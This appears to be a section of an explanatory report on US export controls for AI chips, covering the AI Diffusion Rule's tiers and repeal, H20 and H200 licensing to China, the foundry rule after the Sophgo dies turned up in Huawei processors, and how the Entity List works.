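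| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Taiwan and Germany | No license for companies based there, under a license exception |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil | Limited allocation for each country |
| Third | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation and refuse applications after that. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer each year, needed no license and did not count toward the allocation. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its country's allocation.

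Fifty thousand chips would not have been enough for the largest data centers, so BIS offered a second route for companies it approved as "validated end users", which had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and reporting. A company based in the middle tier could apply for national status, which allowed it to install up to 5.06 billion TPP in a given country by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 320,000 H100s.

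Companies based in the first tier could apply for universal status, under which BIS limited where they could put their chips instead of how many they could have. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the first tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 750,000 in the first tier, including at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have put at most 70,000 in India.

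The percentages were meant to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and close partner countries, even as companies expanded abroad. They also made smuggling less useful, because a country with a small allocation could not import hundreds of thousands of chips unnoticed.

The chip industry objected strongly. Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries with a limited allocation could not be sure of future supply and would turn to China. The rule also divided the European Union, although goods move freely between its members. Ten members, including Germany, were in the first tier, while seventeen, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle tier and faced a limit that did not apply to the first.

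Smith's argument depended on China having chips to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, nearly all for Chinese customers. So China could hardly have supplied the middle tier in the short term. But data centers take years to plan, and governments might reasonably have wanted a supplier that would not ration them later, so Smith's argument was stronger over a decade than over the three years the allocations covered.

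When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it said the rule would have burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It promised a replacement, but its outline remained unclear for eighteen months. The formal repeal in November 2026 ended the tiers, the allocations and the rule's entry for model weights. All five countries that BIS singled out in the repeal had been in the middle tier. They again need licenses, but BIS has set no numerical limit for any of them.

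### The license exceptions that remain

The repeal also removed license exceptions that BIS had created for the tier system, such as the one for small orders. Three exceptions remain important for advanced chips:

| Exception | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) | Less powerful data center chips and powerful gaming chips for D:5 and Macau, after notice to BIS |
| Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) | The same kinds of chips for other restricted destinations, without notice |
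| Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Chips for companies that develop, make or store them, outside D:5 and Macau |

An exporter cannot use license exceptions NAC or ACA for an H100 or H200. Under NAC, the exporter must notify BIS 25 days before shipping, and BIS can then require a license application. BIS kept a third exception, ACM, from the Diffusion Rule. Making a chip often involves several countries, and without ACM a company might need a license each time it sent unfinished or untested chips to a packaging plant in Malaysia.

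### Who decides an application

BIS receives the application, and the Defense, State and Energy Departments can review it. They generally have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, an interagency committee reviews the case, and its chair, who comes from Commerce, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, then to one of cabinet rank, and finally to the president. The 1995 executive order that set up this process requires the agencies to resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

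This process is routine for most goods, and disputes stay at the lower levels. But the president has set the policy for AI chips bound for China himself, and announced it before BIS wrote the corresponding rule. His administration first blocked a chip designed for China, then allowed it in return for a share of revenue, and then allowed a much more powerful chip.

### From the H20 to the H200

The first change came in April 2025, when BIS imposed a license requirement for the H20 by letter. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion because it had large stocks and purchase commitments for a chip it could no longer sell to its intended customers.

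Three months later the administration changed course. Wccftech reported that Nvidia was applying for licenses to resume H20 sales and that US officials had assured the company they would grant them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement about Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on competition with China, promised to question the Commerce Department. He said his committee's investigation had found that the H20 played a significant role in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek.

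In August 2025 BIS issued the first licenses, and President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive "15% or more" but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The arrangement raised little money because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that would be $7.5 million.

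On December 8, 2025, the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would receive 25 percent of the sales. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule in January 2026 and described it in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

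### The limits and conditions of January 2026

The table compares the main chips with the January rule's two limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip that reaches either limit stays under the presumption of denial.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
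| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | About 54,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200's Hopper generation. The TPP limit is less than half a percent above the MI325X's TPP, so BIS apparently set the limit to let that chip qualify.

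The limits exclude the Blackwell chips on the market, but they don't name the generation. A version of the B200 with one die instead of two would be within both limits, with a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000. A one-die B300 would exceed the TPP limit, at about 27,000, because its faster 4-bit arithmetic counts. Reuters reported in 2025 that Nvidia was developing such a chip for China, the B30A. A manufacturer could therefore design a Blackwell chip that meets the limits, although BIS could still refuse the license.

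Meeting the limits only gets an application considered. The applicant also has to show that:

- the sale will not reduce the worldwide production capacity available to US customers;
- the Chinese buyer has procedures for complying with export controls, including screening its own customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product's performance and security.

The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported that China may import no more than half the number of chips sold in the United States, and that buyers may not use them for military purposes.

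The condition about production capacity is hard to verify. TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, and the H200 uses the same generation of high-bandwidth memory as the B200. When memory is scarce, a stack that goes into an H200 for China could have gone into a chip for an American buyer. An applicant can argue that it had spare capacity, but BIS would need detailed knowledge of several companies' supply chains to check.

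The testing condition also lets the government collect a tariff on chips bound for China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and without the condition Nvidia could ship it straight to China. Because a US laboratory must test the chips, they first have to enter the United States. In January 2026 the president imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of a narrow category of chips that included the H200 and MI325X. The tariff applies to chips that arrive for testing before export to China, but not to chips for American data centers.

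### How many chips China has received

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, but on November 19, 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish figures for Nvidia and AMD. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, dates the approvals to between December 2025 and May 2026.

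Even if every approved chip were an H200, the less powerful of the two main models, their combined computing power would be about 13.9 billion TPP. That is more than 17 times the basic three-year allocation that a country such as Poland would have had under the Diffusion Rule.

Deliveries have been far smaller. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 but that none had received any. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". In August Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

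By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports into the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so for licensing purposes the chips had already reached China. But Hong Kong has its own customs system, and Beijing can stop goods there from entering the mainland. The Information had reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run the models on Chinese chips.

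Nvidia's accounts are a partial check on the Reuters figure of 600,000 chips, which came from two unnamed people. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips. A stock of 600,000 would be worth about $18 billion, so Nvidia either had not yet recorded most of those sales or had shipped fewer chips than Reuters's sources believed. Probably tens of thousands of chips had reached Chinese companies on the mainland by November, less than a tenth of what BIS had approved.

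Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping even licensed Hopper chips to China and had left such sales out of its forecast, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

### The case for and against the sales

Kessler defended the January rule by saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that developers write programs for particular hardware, so Chinese engineers who keep using Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to improve the tools for Huawei's chips. Huawei then has fewer customers to pay for its next design, while Nvidia can spend its Chinese revenue on research. Supporters add that the H200 is a generation behind what American companies can buy.

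Beijing's behavior since then complicates this argument, because if the Chinese government limits imports and reserves much of the work for domestic chips, Huawei keeps its customers whatever Washington allows. But Chinese companies still want Nvidia hardware. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. This suggests Nvidia can keep a large Chinese customer base without selling the H200 there.

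The opponents mainly argue that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if domestic chips were an adequate substitute. Each H200 that reaches China therefore gives its buyer computing power that would be hard to get otherwise. The chip is a generation old in the United States, but that matters less than how it compares with the Chinese alternatives.

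Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a January 2026 hearing doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips would help its AI industry and its military. Mast said that China would probably win the race if Nvidia could sell to it freely. BIS has not allowed free sales, so his warning applies to the January policy only to the extent that its conditions fail. In April, after a classified briefing, he and House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford (2026) said that chip controls had strengthened the American lead, but they did not publish the evidence.

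The licensing figures gave opponents a more specific complaint. BIS approved 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total, for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this called into question whether Commerce had done any serious national security review. He spoke of chips "sent" to China, although the figures show only approvals. The Pentagon's list does not itself prohibit exports, and Commerce responded that applicants had to meet significant additional security requirements. One condition is that the buyers will not use the chips for military purposes, but BIS has few ways to check what a Chinese company does inside its own data centers.

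Congress has considered taking the decision away from the executive branch. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42 to 2 for Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would allow Congress to block exports of AI chips to adversaries. The committee's version would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years. Some of the president's supporters opposed the bill as an attack on his authority.

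### Whether the government may charge for a license

The 15 percent arrangement raised the question of whether it violates the Export Control Reform Act, which states that "no fee may be charged" in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. Critics argue that a payment agreed in return for licenses is plainly such a fee. The government's best answer is that the companies were to pay from their sales, after BIS had granted the licenses, so the money was not a charge for handling the application. This is a narrow reading of the law, because if BIS would not have approved the application without the promise to pay, the promise was part of how it considered the application.

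The Constitution's Export Clause separately provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has allowed charges that pay for a service to exporters, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbor tax on exports because exporters paid according to the value of their cargo, which had little to do with their use of the harbor. A share of revenue has the same defect, because checking an application for a $100 million sale does not cost BIS ten times as much as checking one for $10 million.

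One possible defense is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, and a voluntary payment might not be a tax. But a company that must pay to get permission for its exports has little choice, and if this kind of consent were enough, the government could get around the Export Clause entirely. The other possible defense is that the H20 may not be an article "exported from any State", because TSMC makes it in Taiwan and Nvidia can send it to China without its ever entering the United States. This defense is stronger, but the objection based on the Export Control Reform Act applies wherever the chips are made.

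The 25 percent tariff on the H200 avoids some of these problems. The government collects it as an import duty, which the Export Clause does not prohibit, under a 1962 law that allows the president to restrict imports for national security reasons. But routing the chips through the United States creates a new problem, because they then leave for China from a US state. A challenger could argue that the duty is in effect an export tax, since it applies to chips that enter only for testing and exempts those that stay in American data centers.

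A court may never settle the matter, because the companies with the clearest grounds to sue also want the licenses. A 25 percent duty on $2.4 billion of sales would be about $600 million, which Nvidia may well consider a reasonable price for access to the market.

The charge also makes the security policy harder to defend. A payment to the Treasury doesn't make an H200 in a Chinese data center any less dangerous, and if the chip isn't a serious danger there, the case for requiring a license is weak. A charge could still make sense for sales that carry a modest risk, since raising the price reduces the number sold. But the administration has mostly presented the money as a benefit to the United States, and earning money from each approval gives the government a financial reason to approve more.

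## Chips made abroad and the duties of foundries

Nvidia and AMD design most of their AI chips in the United States, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, and some of its customers are Chinese. A chip that TSMC makes for a company in Shanghai can need a US license even if it never passes through the United States and no American seller is involved, because the EAR can cover foreign-made goods in two ways.

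### De minimis and the foreign direct product rule

Under the de minimis rule, US export controls apply to a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for countries such as Iran and Cuba. Only parts that would themselves need a license for the destination count as controlled content. If a German company's $100,000 machine contains $20,000 worth of such parts, the rule covers shipments of the machine to Iran but not to China.

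BIS sometimes sets the threshold for American content at zero, so a single American part brings a foreign-made item under US export controls. It has done this for some lithography machines bound for advanced chip plants. The usual percentages also don't apply under the November 2026 control on data centers, according to Morrison Foerster.

The de minimis rule rarely brings foreign-made AI chips themselves under US export controls. A chip made in Taiwan usually contains no American parts, so its US share is zero. The calculation leaves out the knowledge used to make a product, even though a chip's design may be worth far more than its silicon.

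The foreign direct product rule fills this gap because it depends on how a product is made. It covers a foreign-made item if the maker used certain US technology or software, or used a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology or software. The rule sets no minimum share of US content. Dutch and Japanese companies supply many of the machines in an advanced chip plant, but three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply others that every leading foundry uses. Most chip designers also use American design software. Nearly every advanced chip therefore meets this part of the rule's test, including those that Chinese foundries make.

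BIS has issued about ten versions of the foreign direct product rule, each limited to particular items and to particular destinations or recipients. Without those limits, the rule would cover most of the world's electronics. Some versions apply to certain companies on the Entity List. The version for AI chips is the advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h) of the EAR.

### The advanced computing rule

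The product scope of § 734.9(h) consists of the items in 3A090 and 4A090, the related .z items, and technology for making them. It includes high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and processors from Taiwan. An ordinary phone processor is outside the scope, even though TSMC makes it in the same plant and with the same American machines as the covered processors.

The destination scope is worldwide. In 2023 it mainly covered the restricted country groups and companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it everywhere, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the extension when it repealed most of that rule in November 2026.

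Because the scope is worldwide, an H200 shipped from Taiwan to a Japanese company is subject to the EAR, though it normally needs no license. That status matters if the Japanese company later rents the chip to a Chinese customer, because BIS can apply its data center control only to items subject to the EAR. Under the 2023 scope, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Japan might not have been subject to the EAR.

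A Shanghai company might design an AI chip that TSMC makes on its 7-nanometer process. The die measures 500 square millimeters and performs 190 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 3,040 and its performance density is 6.08, so it falls under 3A090.a.2. It contains no American parts, but TSMC makes it with American equipment, so it meets the product scope of § 734.9(h). TSMC needs a license to send it to Shanghai. Under the headquarters test, TSMC would also need a license to send it to the designer's subsidiary in Ireland.

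The rule can also cover the design file, which tells TSMC how to make the chip. If the Shanghai company used American software to create the file, it needs a US license to send it from China to Taiwan.

All this assumes that TSMC knows how powerful the chip is. A foundry knows the size of the die and the process it used, but it has generally relied on the customer to say what the chip does.

### The dies in Huawei's Ascend processors

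In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, then one of the most powerful Chinese AI processors, and found a die made by TSMC. Huawei was on the Entity List, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining hardware company Bitmain. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

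TSMC made nearly 3 million such dies, according to a Reuters report cited in TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* says the supply was enough for about a million Huawei processors, which use two dies each. Three million dies would make 1.5 million processors, but assembly ruins some dies, and other estimates of the total number of dies are lower. Even a million processors is five times the 200,000 that the head of BIS gave as Huawei's maximum output for 2025.

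South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, a Reuters report from April 2025, cited two unnamed people who said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the Commerce Department's investigation. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply orders worth at least $500 million, or about $170 a die. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reported that the department had not yet taken official action. The department usually begins by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and calculates the fine, and the company has 30 days to respond. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million over $1.1 billion worth of drives for Huawei. No penalty against TSMC appears to have been announced since April 2025.

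To help foundries spot such orders, BIS had told them in October 2023 to treat a chip as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Shanghai chip would not have met the first condition. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimeter, so the die would have about 46 billion. The second condition was also hard for foundries to apply, because a separate packaging company often adds the memory after the die leaves the foundry.

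### The presumption for advanced chips

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the foundry rule. The rule shifted the burden of proof by presuming that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, and it applied this presumption to packagers as well as foundries. A chip counts as advanced if the foundry made it on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors. BIS did not name Sophgo in its explanation, but it wrote that the danger of designers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical", and it added Sophgo to the Entity List the same month.

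A foundry can overcome the presumption if someone BIS trusts vouches for the chip:

| Who vouches | Conditions |
|---|---|
| An approved designer | BIS and other agencies have vetted the company and put it on a list |
| An authorized designer | The company is based in Taiwan or a partner country, has no parent in D:5 or Macau, and gives the foundry information for BIS |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside D:5 and Macau, and the chip is under the transistor limit |
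| An approved packager | BIS has put the packager on a list, and the chip is under the transistor limit |

BIS initially listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, and 24 approved packagers, including TSMC. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau cannot join either list. BIS argued that such companies might be pressured to give foundries false information.

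The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, though BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. On TSMC's 7-nanometer process, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 330 square millimeters. The Shanghai chip is well over the limit, while most phone processors are under it.

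The rule counts transistors across the whole package so that a company cannot avoid it by splitting a chip into smaller dies. If the Shanghai company ordered its chip as two 250-square-millimeter dies, each would have only about 23 billion transistors, but the package would have about 46 billion. The foundry cannot rule this out if the dies go to an unknown packager, so the rule accepts only a statement from an approved packager or from a foundry that does the packaging itself.

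BIS chose the manufacturing process and transistor count because companies can check them. The foundry knows which process it used, but a customer's contract may forbid it to study the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from that file. However, transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. A 270-square-millimeter version of the Shanghai chip, with the same density, would have about 25 billion transistors and a TPP of about 1,640. It would be under the transistor limit but still meet 3A090.a, so a foundry that knew this would need a license.

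The foundry must report to BIS every quarter on its authorized designers, giving their names and addresses, the chips and quantities sold to them, and a completed vetting form for each. The form includes questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying and whether the stated final destination is a freight forwarder. If the answer to such a question is yes, the foundry must resolve the concern before proceeding. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, while many more design them.

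### What changed in November 2026

The two routes based on transistor count did not depend on who had designed the chip. A Chinese company could therefore still use TSMC's advanced processes if TSMC or an approved packager confirmed that the chip had few enough transistors. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, the former US official, warned that front companies could also order custom chips for Chinese firms. In June 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to address orders from Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. They wrote that leaving this gap open would "substantially undermine" every other restriction on China's access to computing power.

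The November rule narrowed the transistor-count routes for overcoming the presumption, based on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Approved and authorized designers keep their own routes. For an affected Chinese designer, the presumption now holds even if the chip has few transistors, so the foundry needs a license unless an exception applies.

TSMC reacted to the rule within a day. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the company had halted affected orders on processes of 16 nanometers and below until customers got licenses. Chinese designers would generally have to use 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. One source said some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process before the rule, but Reuters could not verify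 under what arrangements they had done so.

Samsung also stopped some shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), a Korean article relaying the Financial Times, names ByteDance and Baidu's chip business, Kunlun, as Samsung customers. It says the halt did not cover all their chips and that its scale was unclear.

According to the same article, the main drawback of the change is that it also affects phone chips. In 2025, for example, the phone maker Xiaomi released a processor with 19 billion transistors that TSMC had made on a 3-nanometer process. Under the January 2025 rule, its low transistor count could overcome the presumption. Under the change, a successor would count as a data center AI chip unless BIS licensed it, although nobody would use it to train a large model. An industry source told the Financial Times that the US government would probably approve phone chips,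 but that the delay could seriously disrupt production.

The new test is also easier to evade in one respect, because a foundry can measure a die but has to rely on documents to learn who owns its customer. TSMC's new guidance therefore calls for checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe or Southeast Asia. A front company that hid its Chinese owner and passed as an independent Taiwanese designer would have an advantage over a Chinese designer that disclosed its ownership, because authorized designers face no transistor limit.

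The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats every chip designer that meets its conditions as authorized until a set date, after which only those that have applied for approval are authorized. The date was originally April 13, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

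Under the 2025 rule, an applicant can remain authorized after the deadline, but only until 180 days after it applied. A company that applied on December 31, 2026 would keep its status until June 29, 2027. Read literally, the rule puts early applicants at a disadvantage, because if a company applied in June 2026 and was still waiting for an answer, its 180 days would run out before the deadline. From 2027 on, most designers will have to get BIS's approval or keep their chips under the transistor limit, and affected Chinese designers can do neither.

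### General Prohibition 10 and Huawei's chips

BIS has also tried to deter people from using chips that a foundry should not have made. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it or is about to. This applies even to people who had no part in the violation.

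On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance applying this prohibition to Chinese AI chips, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Under the foreign direct product rule, these chips are subject to the EAR even if a Chinese foundry made them for a Chinese company, because they meet the limits in 3A090 and their manufacturers almost certainly used American software or equipment. Whoever made or delivered them therefore needed a license and probably didn't have one. After the guidance, a buyer could hardly deny having the "knowledge" that the prohibition requires.

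BIS first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but soon replaced that statement with a warning about the risk. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists prison, fines and the loss of export privileges among the possible penalties. BIS made an allowance for people who obtain a chip only to analyze it, which protects firms doing the kind of work that exposed the Sophgo dies.

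China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and undermining that month's trade talks in Geneva. It also warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the US measures might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A multinational company with offices in China could therefore break US law by using Ascend chips, or Chinese law by refusing them on BIS's instructions.

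Critics say the guidance overreaches. On BIS's reasoning, a company in Shenzhen that rents a Chinese chip in a Chinese data center may be violating American law because of machines that a foundry bought years earlier. The European Community made the same complaint in 1982, when the United States used similar rules to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality and that international law did not let a country claim jurisdiction over people abroad because of the technology they held. The Reagan administration withdrew the restrictions within months.

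BIS can argue that a license requirement for foundries has little effect if everyone further down the supply chain may use what a foundry made illegally. The argument is persuasive for an Ascend 910B with a TSMC die, because there is specific evidence of how the die left Taiwan. But for a chip from a Chinese foundry, BIS relies on a general presumption about the foundry's equipment, which the user has no practical way to check.

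In practice, the guidance has the most effect outside China. A week after it appeared, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement about Huawei a day later. Malaysian data centers depend on Nvidia's chips and could not risk losing access to them, whereas a Chinese company that already uses only domestic hardware has much less to lose.

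## What the Entity List is and what a listing does

The Entity List is a table in Supplement No. 4 to part 744 of the EAR. It names foreign companies, universities, government bodies and individuals, sorted by country, and gives the license requirement for each. BIS created the list in 1997 for buyers connected with weapons of mass destruction. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) opened it to parties that threaten US security or foreign policy in other ways, and BIS now uses that broader standard to list AI companies and chip designers.

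### One entry, column by column

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Sophgo and 15 related companies. Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer whose TSMC-made dies matched one in a Huawei AI processor. The table gives the main company's entry from BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), with the addresses shortened.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Country | China |
| Entity | Sophgo Technologies Ltd. |
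| Entity (aliases) | Beijing Sophgo; Beijing Suanneng Technology Co., Ltd; Sophgo; SOPHON |
| Entity (addresses) | Building 8, No. 8 Kegu 1st Street, Beijing; Building 6, Yard 9, Fenghao East Road, Beijing |
| License requirement | All items subject to the EAR, with footnote 4 |
| License review policy | Presumption of denial |
| Federal Register citation | Volume 90, page 4621, January 16, 2025 |

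Exporters check a customer's name and address against the entity column, so the aliases matter. An order might use "Sophgo" or the company's Chinese name, "Suanneng". BIS sometimes gets these details wrong. The introduction to the Sophgo rule calls one of the companies Chengdu Suanfeng, but the entry itself, which has the legal force, is for Chengdu Suanze.

The reason for a listing appears in the Federal Register rule, not in the table, and BIS usually explains it only briefly. For example, BIS wrote that the Sophgo companies contributed to advanced chips that help China develop weapons and surveillance systems, supplied Chinese public security agencies and might divert goods to Huawei. It did not describe its evidence or mention the TSMC dies.

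Some entries consist only of an address. BIS can list an address if several listed companies use it, or if BIS doesn't know the name of the company there. Every company that uses the address then faces the same license requirement. In June 2024 BIS listed eight addresses in Hong Kong.

### The standard for listing

The legal test for listing a party is in § 744.11 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*. BIS must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

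This is a low standard. American police need "specific and articulable facts" to stop someone briefly on the street, and a conviction requires far more. BIS can list a party over a risk of future conduct, without showing that the party broke a law. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, and six other companies in Southeast Asia because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. The seven companies were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026).

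Section 744.11 gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the military of a government that sponsors terrorism;
- making, servicing or transferring conventional weapons against US interests;
- preventing US officials from checking how a buyer uses its goods;
- behaving in a way that creates a risk of export violations.

None of these examples is about designing AI chips, but BIS isn't limited to them, so it could list Sophgo under the general test. A company can end up on the list through no fault of its own if its government keeps US officials from inspecting it. BIS can't use § 744.11 to list a US company or citizen.

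### Who decides

The End-User Review Committee decides whom to list. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any of these agencies can propose a change to the list, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait.

The committee can add a party by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, according to CustomsMobile's *Procedures for End-User Review Committee Entity List and 'Military End User' (MEU)*, a copy of the rules from August 2026. A majority is three votes whether the committee has four members or five.

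That veto can be overridden on appeal. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to the same senior committees that settle disputes over licenses, and finally to the president. These committees don't need to be unanimous, so if Commerce wants to remove a company and Defense refuses, Commerce can try to outvote Defense at the next level.

### Getting off the list

A listed party can ask for removal by writing to the committee's chair. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may remove a party that has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare. That seems low for a company that has to answer evidence it may never have seen, because the procedure includes no hearing and no right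 to see the government's file.

A party can improve its chances of removal by committing to stronger export compliance. In November 2025 BIS removed one Chinese company, and six aliases from another company's entry, partly because the parties had made such commitments, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*. BIS says the committee also reviews the whole list every year, so a party can in principle be removed without asking.

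If the committee refuses, the party can't use the Commerce Department's ordinary appeals process and has little recourse in court. A company can normally challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge can overturn the decision if it is arbitrary or lacks evidence. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's listing decisions from such review. It also lets BIS list a party without first giving notice or inviting comments.

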